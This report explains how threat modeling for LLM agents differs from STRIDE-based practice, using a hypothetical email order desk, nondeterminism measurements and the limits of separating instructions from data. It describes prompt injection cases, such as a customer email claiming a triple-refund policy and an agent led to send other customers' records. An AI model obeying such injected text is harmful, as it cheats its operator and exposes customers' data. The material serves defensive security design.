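# Threat Modeling for AI Systems and How It Differs from Traditional Threat Modeling

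## Threat modeling before AI, and the argument for a different practice

Threat modeling is the practice of working out what could go wrong with a system and deciding what to do about it, usually while the system is still being designed. The result is a threat model, which usually contains a diagram of the system, a list of threats and the team's chosen response to each one. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners jointly define the practice as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Because these representations are drawings and descriptions, analysts can start before anyone has written code, when changes are still easy to make.

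Microsoft has had written methods for threat modeling since 1999, according to *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008). Adam Shostack ran the threat modeling part of the company's development process when he wrote the paper, and now teaches the subject as a consultant. For most of the years since 1999, the systems under analysis were ordinary programs. Then software makers began to build large language models into mail, search and customer service, and Microsoft, among others, argued that threat modeling had to change as a result. Judging that claim requires a fairly exact understanding of the existing practice.

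### Assets, diagrams and STRIDE

A team begins with its assets, the things it wants to protect. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for all kinds of software, lists tangible assets such as credit card data and medical images, and intangible ones such as customer trust and system availability.

Next the team draws the system, most often as a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) gives the symbols that Microsoft used. A circle is a process (a running program), two parallel lines are a data store such as a database, a rectangle is an outside party such as a person or someone else's server, and an arrow is a data flow. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. The diagram shows whatever lies beyond that line only as an outside party, because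 an attacker there need not use the company's software or follow its protocols. When data crosses the line, the system usually needs to check who sent it, whether they were allowed to send it, and whether it has the right form.

Just drawing the diagram can reveal problems. Hernan and colleagues work through the example of a sales-reporting system, whose first diagram showed a database that nobody read. The customer had not mentioned any readers because they had nothing to do with the problem at hand. But somebody would read that database, and a diagram without those readers leaves out every threat that involves them.

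For the search itself many teams use a checklist with the name STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, set out for Microsoft's own product groups. It appeared in an internal company journal, and outsiders could not read it for over a decade, as Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* recounts. The letters stand for six types of threat:

- spoofing, or claiming a false identity;
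- tampering, or changing data without permission;
- repudiation, or doing something and then denying it;
- information disclosure, or showing data to people who should not see it;
- denial of service, or making a system unusable;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that nobody granted.

Kohnfelder and Garg also distinguished three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A threat is a possible event, "malicious or otherwise", that could harm the system. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the event possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. For example, if a payroll file has no access check, the missing check is the vulnerability and the possibility that a stranger could read the file is the threat.

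Asking all six questions about every arrow and box would waste time, so Microsoft's teams narrowed them by type of element. For data flows and data stores, Hernan and colleagues ask about tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For outside parties, they ask about spoofing and repudiation. They ask all six questions only about processes. This produces a finite list of questions that people who are not security experts can work through in a meeting. According to Microsoft's general guide, STRIDE helps novices avoid gaps, but it can miss design flaws that only someone who thinks like an attacker will notice.

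### Four questions and four responses

STRIDE answers one question out of four. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives the set:

1. "What are we working on?" The diagram helps answer this.
2. "What can go wrong?" STRIDE helps the team search for threats.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" The team chooses a response to each threat.
4. "Did we do a good job?" The team reviews its analysis and its safeguards.

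Shostack worked on the phrasing of the questions between 2006 and 2014 and objects when people paraphrase it. In his view, "What are we building?" would lead a team to analyze everything that already exists, where change is expensive, when it could look at the part now under construction. "How are we going to fix it?" would rule out the decision to leave something alone. The Manifesto, which Shostack co-wrote, changed the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack acknowledges that the new wording suits organizations that are just starting, but thinks it draws attention away from the long-term view, because nobody can say in advance what "good enough" would be.

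The third question has four standard answers. A team can remove the threat, typically by dropping the feature that creates it. It can mitigate the threat, making it less likely or less harmful. It can transfer the risk to someone else, such as an insurer or a supplier. Or it can accept the risk. Shostack lists these four answers, as does *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP. Acceptance is an old option, and Kohnfelder and Garg already let teams leave some denial-of-service threats unaddressed as long as they gave their reasons. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for groups that write web standards, lists it among the things a threat model should record.

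### Other things people call a threat model

In *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a recap of his Black Hat talk on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack complains that people use "threat modeling" in very different ways. Some security communities also use "threat" to mean the attacker rather than the harm, according to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*. In writing about AI, two other uses of "threat model" cause most of the confusion.

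In a machine-learning paper, the threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A paper on image recognition might assume an attacker who has the model's full internals and may alter each pixel by a tiny amount. The paper's results hold under that assumption, but the researchers need not ask whether any company's product faces such an attacker. A reader who applies the paper's success rate to a real product has to check that separately.

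An AI developer's safety framework is the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a powerful model needs before release. In such a framework, a threat model is a pathway to severe harm. In a typical one, a person with little training asks a model for help and uses its knowledge of biology to make a weapon. The threat is to the public, and the model may be working exactly as designed.

Microsoft's proposal is instead about the analysis of a particular system by the people who build it, and this report uses "threat model" in that sense from here on.

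### An order desk with a fixed parser

A hypothetical wholesaler of kitchen supplies illustrates the method. It runs an order desk by email, where customers ask where an order is or request refunds for returned goods. The desk looks up the customer in a database of 40,000 records, replies, and issues a refund if one is due.

In the first version, messages are read by a parser, a program that picks fixed fields out of text. Customers put the word STATUS or REFUND in the subject line and their customer number and order number in the body. If a message has that form, the program looks up the record, fills in a reply template and, for a refund, sends an instruction to the payment provider. Any other message goes to a clerk.

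The diagram has one process, the order desk program. It has two data stores, the customer records and a log. There are three outside parties: the customers, the payment provider, and the office system through which staff maintain the records and read the log. Seven data flows connect them. Mail comes in, replies go out, a record travels to the program, a refund instruction travels to the provider, entries go into the log, staff updates go into the records, and the log goes to the office system. Under the rules of Hernan and colleagues that makes six questions for the process, six for the stores, six for the outside parties and 21 for the flows, or 39 in all. Many have the same answer. The main entries look like this:

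| Threat | At the order desk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone writes in a customer's name. | The program compares the sender's address and the order number with the record, and replies only to the address on file. |
| Tampering | Someone alters a message on its way, or changes a record. | The mail servers encrypt the connection. The program can read records but has no right to change them. |
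| Repudiation | A customer takes a refund and later denies having asked for it. | The program stores the original message and logs every refund with its time. |
| Information disclosure | A customer receives another customer's data. | The program looks up one record, the sender's. The template has slots for the order status and the refund amount, nothing more. |
| Denial of service | A flood of mail holds up real requests. | The program limits messages per sender. The wholesaler accepts a day's delay if a larger flood comes. |
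| Elevation of privilege | A customer gets the program to do what only staff may decide, such as paying for goods that never came back. | The program knows two requests. It pays only if staff have marked the goods as returned, and only the price on the record. |

This system uses all four responses. The program deletes attachments unopened, which eliminates a class of threats. A contract with the payment provider transfers part of the fraud risk. The delay after a large flood is an accepted risk, and the remaining risks are mitigated. The parser also accepts only digits in its number fields, so a customer cannot use them to enter text that the database might execute as a command.

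The table still omits an attack that Hernan and colleagues also missed at first in their sales-reporting example. After going through every element, they checked a published list of known attacks and realized that a salesperson could submit a genuine report twice, count the sales double and win a trip to Hawaii. Finding this attack required having the list, but no cleverness. At the order desk, a customer could similarly send a genuine refund request twice, so the wholesaler asks the payment provider to reject a second refund on the same order number.

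### The same desk with an agent

Customers dislike the form. Many write messages like "half the cups arrived broken, can I have the money back for those?", and a clerk has to handle each one. So the wholesaler replaces the parser with a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on everything in its input. In this system, the input, or prompt, contains the wholesaler's instructions ("You handle returns and order questions; be polite; refund only returned or damaged goods"), the customer's message, and whatever the system has looked up so far.

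Text alone moves no money, so the wholesaler also supplies tools. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call: it writes out the tool's name and the values to use, and ordinary code carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt. A system in which an LLM chooses actions and carries them out this way is an agent. The order desk agent has four tools:

- read mail, which fetches the next message;
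- read record, which takes a customer number and returns that customer's record;
- send mail, which takes an address and a text;
- issue refund, which takes an order number and an amount.

The diagram is almost unchanged, with the same circle, stores and arrows, and the dotted line in the same place. Some entries in the table also stay the same. Encryption still protects messages in transit, the database still rejects changes from the order desk, and a flood of mail is still a threat, though each message now costs more to process.

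The first difficulty is with elevation of privilege. The old entry could list everything a customer's message could cause, because the program recognized two requests and ignored all other text. The agent instead receives the customer's full message in the same prompt as the wholesaler's instructions, and either can affect which tool the model calls and with what values. A message might claim that the wholesaler's policy changed last week and that damaged goods now earn a triple refund. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. The old rule "only digits in this field" has no equivalent in the new version, which is meant to let customers write what they like.

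The old response to information disclosure relied on the program looking up only the sender's record and on the template having only two slots. Now the model chooses the customer number that it passes to the read-record tool, and it writes the reply freely. Nothing in the four tools as described stops it from reading other customers' records and sending their contents to any address. One message could expose up to 40,000 records instead of one.

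Repudiation changes less visibly. The log still shows that the agent refunded order 5512 at 10:40. With the parser, anyone could rerun the program on the stored message and see the same fields lead to the same payment. With an LLM, the same message may lead to a different result on the next run, and asking the agent for its reasons does not establish why it paid. The recap on the Shostack + Friends Blog describes an LLM's account of its own mistake as a plausible-sounding story, not the actual reason. A customer who says "I only asked a question, your system decided to pay me" is therefore harder to answer.

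The old entry for spoofing still holds if ordinary code compares the sender's address with the record before the agent sees the message. If the wholesaler relies on the agent to judge whether the writer is who they claim to be, the entry becomes a guess about how easily a stranger could convince the agent of a false identity.

The entries that fail all cited a property of the code, such as "the program knows two requests", which a reviewer could confirm by reading the code. The wholesaler can still write "the agent refunds only returned or damaged goods" in the same cell, but that sentence is an instruction in the prompt, and the evidence for it is how the agent behaved in tests. The table also never had a row for some failures, such as a courteous reply that promises an honest customer a discount the wholesaler does not offer.

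### Microsoft's argument in five steps

*Threat modeling AI applications*, a February 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, names three characteristics of AI systems that change threat modeling. First, the same input can produce different outputs on different runs (nondeterminism), so a team has to consider a range of behavior, including rare and severe cases. Second, models tend to follow instructions because developers train them to be helpful and compliant. Third, tools and memory extend the system, so one misreading can lead to a payment or a sent message before anyone checks.

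From this Microsoft draws a conclusion about what threat modeling should aim for. Laid out in order, the argument has five steps:

1. Traditional threat modeling assumes predictable software whose risks a team can mitigate completely. Microsoft says both parts outright: the practice grew up around "deterministic software", and it "assumes that risks can be 100% mitigated".
2. Nobody can fully control the behavior of an AI model. This step is a reconstruction. The nearest wording is the post's opening admission, "We cannot anticipate every misuse or emergent behavior in AI systems", which concerns foresight more than control.
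3. So no designer can guarantee that the model will behave correctly. This too is a reconstruction, though Microsoft comes close when it says that its recommended safeguards "assume the model may misunderstand intent".
4. So design should limit the blast radius, which is everything that could be read, changed or set in motion if a component failed in the worst way. Microsoft recommends this explicitly, "rather than enforcing perfect behavior".
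5. The risk that remains is "an expected property of non-determinism" and, in Microsoft's words, "not a failure of engineering".

The argument depends on the two unstated steps to explain why the old aim is out of reach. Without them, it would go straight from a remark about how older software behaved to advice about how to build new software. A critic could also challenge these steps, since failing to foresee a model's behavior is different from failing to control it. For example, a locked door controls what a visitor can do even if no one has foreseen what the visitor wants.

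The practical content is in step 4, where the post lists safeguards built into the structure of the system. Most of them apply directly to the order desk. The wholesaler would keep its own instructions separate from customers' text and mark that text as untrusted. It would give each tool the narrowest access that the task allows, a rule called least privilege. The send-mail tool would accept only addresses from an approved list. A clerk would approve any refund that is large or hard to reverse, and a filter would check outgoing replies for data that should not leave the company. Narrower tools and an address list limit the harm when the model misreads text, though they don't make it read more accurately.

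Microsoft also wants teams to list users' safety, their trust in what the system tells them, and the integrity of the prompt among the assets to protect. It treats the place where a program combines instructions, retrieved documents and messages into one prompt as a separate security boundary, although an ordinary data flow diagram of the order desk would hide that place inside a single circle. And it tells teams to decide in advance what the system must never do, whatever the benefit.

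### Forerunners

Most of this had been in circulation for some time. In February 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced a paper on securing AI and machine learning that covered "net-new security engineering challenges". That November, in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) turned the subject into questions for a security review. They had mostly classifiers in mind, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. They named data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training examples, as the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. They told teams to change how they view trust boundaries and to assume that the training data is already compromised.

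They wrote that their guidance "supplements" existing practice, and they gave a traditional parallel for most attacks. Altering an input so that a model puts it in the attacker's chosen category corresponds to remote elevation of privilege, since the attacker "is now in control of your model". Recovering private training data through clever queries corresponds to information disclosure.

Shostack replied in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, and was unsure that trust boundaries needed a new view. He argued that if training data comes from outside, there is a boundary where it enters, and the team should draw it. A companion document had described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a healthy patient looks ill, supposedly without any special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and found the claim doubtful, because to have any effect the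 attacker would have to put the altered image back into the clinic's image store, which takes privileges and is ordinary tampering. He conceded that analysts using STRIDE would probably not discover such attacks without special training, and he left open whether to treat them as subsets of STRIDE or as a new list.

The closest precursor of steps 2 to 4 came from outside Microsoft. Writing for the security consultancy NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) proposed in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that designers treat a language model as a potential threat actor. Because models are probabilistic, designers "cannot rely on machine learning models to self-moderate", so they should deny a model any asset they would not give an attacker. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than Microsoft's version, because few wholesalers would give a potential attacker a tool for looking up 40,000 customers,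 even with a log and an approval step.

By 2026 the claims had become stronger. On 3 February, shortly before the threat modeling post, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI systems "collapse" the trust boundaries of conventional software and that traditional threat models fail to account for attacks such as prompt injection. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine similarly argues that STRIDE assumed deterministic software and that AI systems can be given statistical assurance at most.

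Microsoft has not settled on one description of the change. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, published shortly before a security conference in March 2026, says its threat modeling guidance explains why the traditional kind "breaks down for AI". The same announcement recommends least privilege and designing as if an attacker were already inside, and adds, "These aren't new principles." Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, an undated short version for engineers, says the practice "extends" the traditional one. These descriptions imply different amounts of work for the order desk. If the older practice can be extended, the wholesaler keeps its table, rewrites the cells that relied on the parser and adds some rows. If it breaks down, the wholesaler needs a different table, and it is not obvious why the entries for intercepted mail and floods should have stayed the same.

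## Nondeterminism and unpredictability

Microsoft puts nondeterminism first among the characteristics that change threat modeling, and attributes residual risk to it. Strictly, a nondeterministic system can give different outputs for the same input, but people writing about language models often use the word more loosely. They call a model nondeterministic when it picks its words at random, the server's arithmetic varies, a small change in wording changes the answer, or nobody has written down what the right answer would be. Only the first two fit the strict meaning, and engineers can switch both off, with tradeoffs. Sensitivity to wording and the lack of a written standard would remain, and they cause most of the difficulty.

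### Random choice of tokens

At each step, an LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by replacing each score z with exp(z/T) and dividing by the sum of these values over all tokens. T is the temperature, a setting the developer chooses. The program then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

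Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the case of a customer-support agent that is about to name its next action. To keep the sums small, they pretend that the vocabulary has only four tokens:

| Next action | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 21.4% |
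| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in both columns, but the agent denies the request about once in 13 runs at the higher temperature and about once in a thousand at the lower one. Sampling a different token often changes only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which tool an agent runs. The tool's result then goes into the next prompt, so two runs that differ by one token can have different outcomes.

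Developers can remove the draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the token with the highest score. This agent would then always look up the order. Hydari and Iqbal note that text produced this way can become repetitive. And if the highest-scoring token is wrong, the agent will be wrong on every run. A developer who wants to keep the variety can instead fix the seed, the starting value for the computer's random number generator, because the same seed produces the same draws.

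### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

A hosted model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. An LLM does a huge number of additions for every token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

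*Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a preprint, attributes the change in order between runs to the arbitrary order of execution in large parallel systems. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, disputes this. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip, gives exactly the same result each time, even though the chip's many cores work in parallel. The order changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the chip's routines (kernels) split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

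To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

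Both birthplaces are correct, so the difference did no harm. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) is closer to the order desk because it measures agents that use tools. The researchers ran 80 multi-step tasks on ten configurations of models and serving software, at temperature zero and one request at a time so that the batch could not vary. They varied prefix caching, which lets a server reuse its earlier calculations when a new prompt begins like an old one. With caching off, they ran every task twice, and none of the 800 pairs of runs differed. With caching on, between 36.2% and 91.2% of tasks, depending on the configuration, came out differently from the uncached run. Between 8.8% and 77.5% differed from one cached run to the next.

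These figures count a task as different if even one token changed, so some of the runs may have differed only in wording. On a set of school mathematics problems, caching changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. In the controlled tests, the server gave the same answer whenever the researchers restored the same cache. But the contents of the cache are not part of the request, so someone investigating an incident needs more than a log of requests to reproduce an answer.

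Making a model's output repeatable slows it down. In a separate test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab found that a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 when the output had to be repeatable, or 42 after some improvement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the makers of the serving program SGLang reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 requests served together ran at 931 tokens per second, but at 415 when one of them had to be repeatable, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels. Their system generates all text at full speed, then rechecks it in a fixed order and redoes the parts that fail, but only for requests that must be repeatable. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes padding batches to a fixed size while the model generates text, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput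 than with batch-invariant kernels. Its guarantee does not extend to a change of hardware or kernel version. A wholesaler that rents its model from a provider usually has no control over the kernels, batching or hardware.

### Small changes of input

An agent that always responds the same way to the same input could still treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures this as one part of reliability. It rewords instructions without changing their meaning, then divides the agent's accuracy on the new wording by its accuracy on the original. It runs similar tests with reordered data fields and renamed tool parameters. Across 15 models, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

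Even a deterministic system can be this sensitive to small changes in its input. A cryptographic hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, gives a completely different fingerprint if one letter of the file changes. Security engineers rely on it because its specification determines the correct fingerprint for every file. But nobody can predict which changes in wording will affect an LLM's output. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026) adds that changes to the rest of the prompt or the model's configuration can have the same effect, so a message that passed its test alone may fail when the agent has also looked up a long customer record.

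No setting turns this off. The wholesaler could go back to fixed subject lines and number fields, but then it wouldn't need the model.

### No full description of correct output

The parser's programmer could say what the program should do with every possible message. But the wholesaler told the agent to "refund only returned or damaged goods", which leaves some cases unclear. Two clerks might disagree about whether a cup with a hairline crack in the glaze counts as damaged, or a set of intact cups in a crushed gift box, and no document would settle the matter.

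*Nondeterminism's not the problem*, an essay comparing LLMs with compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine code), argues that the main difficulty is the lack of a specification for how an LLM will respond to a prompt. Java has an 892-page language specification, and if a program's behavior departs from the specification, there is a bug in the Java tools that somebody can fix. When an LLM's output isn't what the prompt's writer wanted, there is no such bug to fix.

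The wholesaler can still write exact rules for parts of the job, such as "a refund never exceeds the price on the record", and ordinary code can check them. It can't write exact rules for the whole job without losing what it paid for. The essay points out that a prompt with exact semantics starts to look like a programming language.

### Two thought experiments

Nondeterminism may not explain the residual risk in AI systems, although Microsoft calls that risk "an expected property of non-determinism". If nondeterminism were the cause, removing it should remove most of the risk, and a system that relies on random choice should be hard to trust.

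Suppose first that the wholesaler pays to make its agent perfectly repeatable. Its staff test the agent on 5,000 real customer messages, and it handles all of them properly. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the ones that make sense still vastly outnumber any test set. At least one of them would very likely get the agent to refund a whole order for one broken cup. Repeatability helps an attacker who finds that message, because the agent will make the same mistake every time it receives it.

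Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p, and computing (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Ordinary programs also have untested inputs, but a reviewer can read the parser's code and see that every malformed message goes to a clerk, without testing each one. Nobody can yet check an LLM's behavior this way by reading its billions of numerical parameters.

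Some programs use random choice on purpose. Software that generates encryption keys, for example, needs large prime numbers and commonly finds them with the Miller-Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2ˢ · d, where d is odd. It picks a random base a between 2 and n − 2, computes the remainder of aᵈ divided by n, and then squares the result s − 1 times, taking the remainder modulo n each time. The number passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or if any remainder is n − 1.

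A prime always passes. A composite number usually fails, but it can pass with some bases. For 91, which is 7 × 13, d is 45 and there is nothing to square. Base 2 leaves the remainder 57, so 91 fails. Base 10 leaves 90, so 91 passes. For any odd composite number above 9, provably at most a quarter of the bases give a false pass (for 91, it is 16 of the 88). The chance that a composite number passes k rounds with independently chosen bases is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million after ten rounds.

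A randomized primality test can give different answers about the same number on different runs, and engineers still trust it. Making it repeatable could make it worse. A version that always used base 2 would accept 2,047 (23 × 89) as prime every time, and an attacker could search for such numbers in advance.

Nondeterminism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the difficulty. Miller-Rabin has an exact definition of the right answer and a proof that covers every input, and the order desk agent has neither. Microsoft's sentence is wrong as an explanation, although its post also mentions the "highly complex input space" and models' uneven performance across languages, which explain the remaining risk much better. A team that took Microsoft's sentence literally might set the temperature to zero and consider the problem solved.

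Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece makes a similar mistake when it argues that AI systems allow only statistical assurance because their outcomes are not reproducible. The assurance for Miller-Rabin is also statistical, and it is stronger than what most ordinary software can offer. The assurance for the agent is weaker because it rests on samples. If all 5,000 test messages go well, a standard calculation puts the failure rate below about 0.06% with 95% confidence, but only for messages that resemble the test messages. An attacker will write messages that don't, so researchers measure attack success rates separately.

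### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability is still useful. Gond and colleagues list debugging, integration tests and auditing among the reasons developers ask for it. Suppose the wholesaler edits its prompt, reruns an old test message, and the agent now denies the refund. If the system is repeatable and nothing else has changed, the edit caused the denial. If the system isn't repeatable, the denial may be due to chance, and the team has to run both versions many times to find out. Rare failures are also easier to miss. An outcome with a probability of 7.9%, like the denial at temperature 2, will not appear in ten test runs about 44% of the time.

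Repeatability also helps after an incident. If a customer denies having asked for a refund, a wholesaler with a repeatable system could replay the message, then delete one sentence at a time to see which deletion stops the payment. This test gives much better evidence of why the agent paid than the agent's own explanation does.

A replay needs more than the message. Hydari and Iqbal would log the full prompt as the system assembled it, the results that the tools returned and the decoding settings. The tool results are needed because a seed does not restore a customer record that staff have since edited. Given the caching experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer*, the log should also include the state of the server's cache. Gond and colleagues suspect that the slowdown is why deterministic serving is now largely confined to debugging and verification. If the wholesaler likewise investigates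 on a slow, repeatable copy while customers use a fast one, the replay shows what the copy does, which may differ from what the live agent did. The log of the live agent's actions therefore remains the main evidence.

### From one output to a range

The parser's threat model could give one outcome for each kind of message. "Half the cups arrived broken, can I have the money back for those?" went to a clerk. For the agent, the analyst has to write down a range:

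| What the agent might do | Consequence | How the wholesaler would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Refund half the cups | None, this is correct | |
| Ask for a photograph first | A delay | The customer may complain |
| Refund the whole order | A small loss, or a large one if word gets around | Only by comparing refunds with claims |
| Promise replacements that nobody sends | An angry customer | The customer complains |
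| Copy other customers' records into the reply | Disclosure of up to 40,000 records | Perhaps never, unless something checks outgoing mail |

The analyst does not have to predict which of these outcomes will happen, but the list must include the severe ones. The agent's four tools are a better guide to those than customers' messages, because the messages can vary endlessly while the agent can act only through its tools. The list should include everything the tools permit, however unlikely it seems.

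Microsoft warns that a behavior seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment. That would require billions of interactions a day. At 1,000 messages a day, the order desk would see such a behavior about once in three years. Microsoft concludes that severity should determine a threat's priority and likelihood should shape the response, with people handling the rare severe cases and automatic controls handling the frequent ones. It also rejects the traditional practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, at least for massive-scale systems. But part of the mistake it describes is leaving the number of interactions out of that calculation.

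A better reason to keep severity and likelihood separate is that combining them can hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare grave ones. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, and the gravest kind has a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of its tasks therefore scores 0.975, as does one that commits the gravest kind in 2.5% of its tasks, but few wholesalers would consider the two equally acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

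### Race conditions and clerks

Analysts of large conventional systems already had to think this way sometimes. Suppose the wholesaler runs two copies of the old parser to keep up with the mail. A customer sends the same refund request twice, and each copy picks up one message. Both check the log, find no earlier refund, and pay. On most days one copy is a little faster, and the second payment never happens. This is a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on timing, and it means that even a conventional program can behave differently from run to run and, on rare occasions, make a costly error. Aviation has long used explicit figures for such rare events. Rabanser and colleagues cite its target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

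*But LLMs are not deterministic!*, another essay, argues that engineers can make LLM systems reliable with layers and error handling, as they already do with conventional computers, which also contain nondeterministic parts. This is partly right, but a layer can only correct an error that it can recognize. A network detects a damaged packet because the checksum doesn't match, and the wholesaler can rule out the double payment because the rule "one refund per order" is exact. A refund for the wrong number of cups looks like any other refund, so a layer can't recognize the error.

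The closest precedent for an AI agent is a human clerk, who reads free text, may decide the same case differently on different days, and can be swayed by a sad story. Companies have never had a full specification of how their clerks behave, and have managed the risk with spending limits, second signatures and records of who did what. The comparison has limits. A clerk who kept receiving variants of the same message would get suspicious and warn the others, but a stranger can try a thousand variants on an agent overnight, and one that works is likely to work on every copy of the same model.

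In the order desk's data flow diagram, however, the staff appeared only behind the office system, which was an outside party. Under Microsoft's rules, the analyst asks only about spoofing and repudiation for an outside party. The agent brings a clerk's kind of judgment inside a process, where the analyst has to ask about all six types of threat and used to find the answers by reading the code.

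## Prompt injection and the missing boundary between instructions and data

The order desk's diagram has a dotted line between the customers and the program, which the parser's code enforced. With the agent, the line is still in the diagram, but nothing inside the model enforces it, and prompt injection exploits this. Programmers fixed a similar problem with databases, and their fix helps show what the agent lacks.

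### How a database keeps input apart from commands

Suppose the wholesaler's website lets customers look up an order by surname. Most databases take their commands in a language with the name SQL, and a careless programmer might build the command by pasting the surname into it:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Miller'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. A customer named O'Brien would break this page, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing mark and tries to parse the rest of the name as SQL. An attacker can do this deliberately by typing a closing mark followed by their own SQL. This is SQL injection, and it might return every order in the table instead of one.

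The fix is a parameterized query:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The program sends this line and the surname separately. The database determines the operation from the line alone, then puts the surname in the slot as a value to compare. Whatever the customer typed, the database only looks for orders under that name. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* notes that all the SQL code stays within the application. A reviewer can confirm this by reading one line, without testing any surnames.

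GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) points out that some parts of a query, such as the column to sort by, cannot be parameters. Programmers usually let the customer pick that column from a fixed list. A parameterized query also guarantees only that the input never becomes a command, so a customer can still type someone else's surname.

### One email, one sequence of tokens

Now take the email from the customer with the broken cups. Once the agent has fetched the email and the customer's record, the prompt might look like this:

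| Tokens | Content | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | The wholesaler's instructions and the descriptions of the four tools | The wholesaler |
| 401–440 | The email | Anyone with an email account |
| 441–560 | The customer's record | Staff, except for a delivery note in the customer's own words |

The model converts each token into a list of numbers. It then recalculates these numbers many times, each time mixing in information from earlier tokens, and finally scores every possible next token. The mixing depends on the content of the text and on what the model learned in training. No step checks who wrote a token and restricts its effects accordingly.

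Chat software sorts messages into roles such as system, user and tool, then joins them into one sequence with special tokens that mark each role, as *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Well-written software also stops customers from typing those tokens. But these markers are only more tokens in the sequence, and the model's response to them is learned. nccdavid warns that when a program separates fields with something as plain as a line break, an attacker can write text that looks like the start of another field. Cleaning up the input may not help, because a model can interpret text as a new field even when the syntax is wrong.

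The email has to have some influence on the agent. Microsoft (2025), in a post on defending against indirect prompt injection (injection through content the model processes), observes that developers include text in a prompt because it may affect the output. The wholesaler wants "half the cups arrived broken" to affect whether a refund goes out and for how many cups, but not the refund policy.

### The NCSC's argument

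David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued in December 2025 that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because it leads people to expect a similar fix. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the piece. His argument has four steps:

1. SQL injection and its relatives have a fix because the underlying technology processes data and instructions differently. The fix enforces that difference.
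2. An LLM has no such difference inside it. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
3. So there is no counterpart to the parameterized query, and it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.
4. So designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and reduce both the chance of an attack and its impact. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, it may be a poor use for an LLM.

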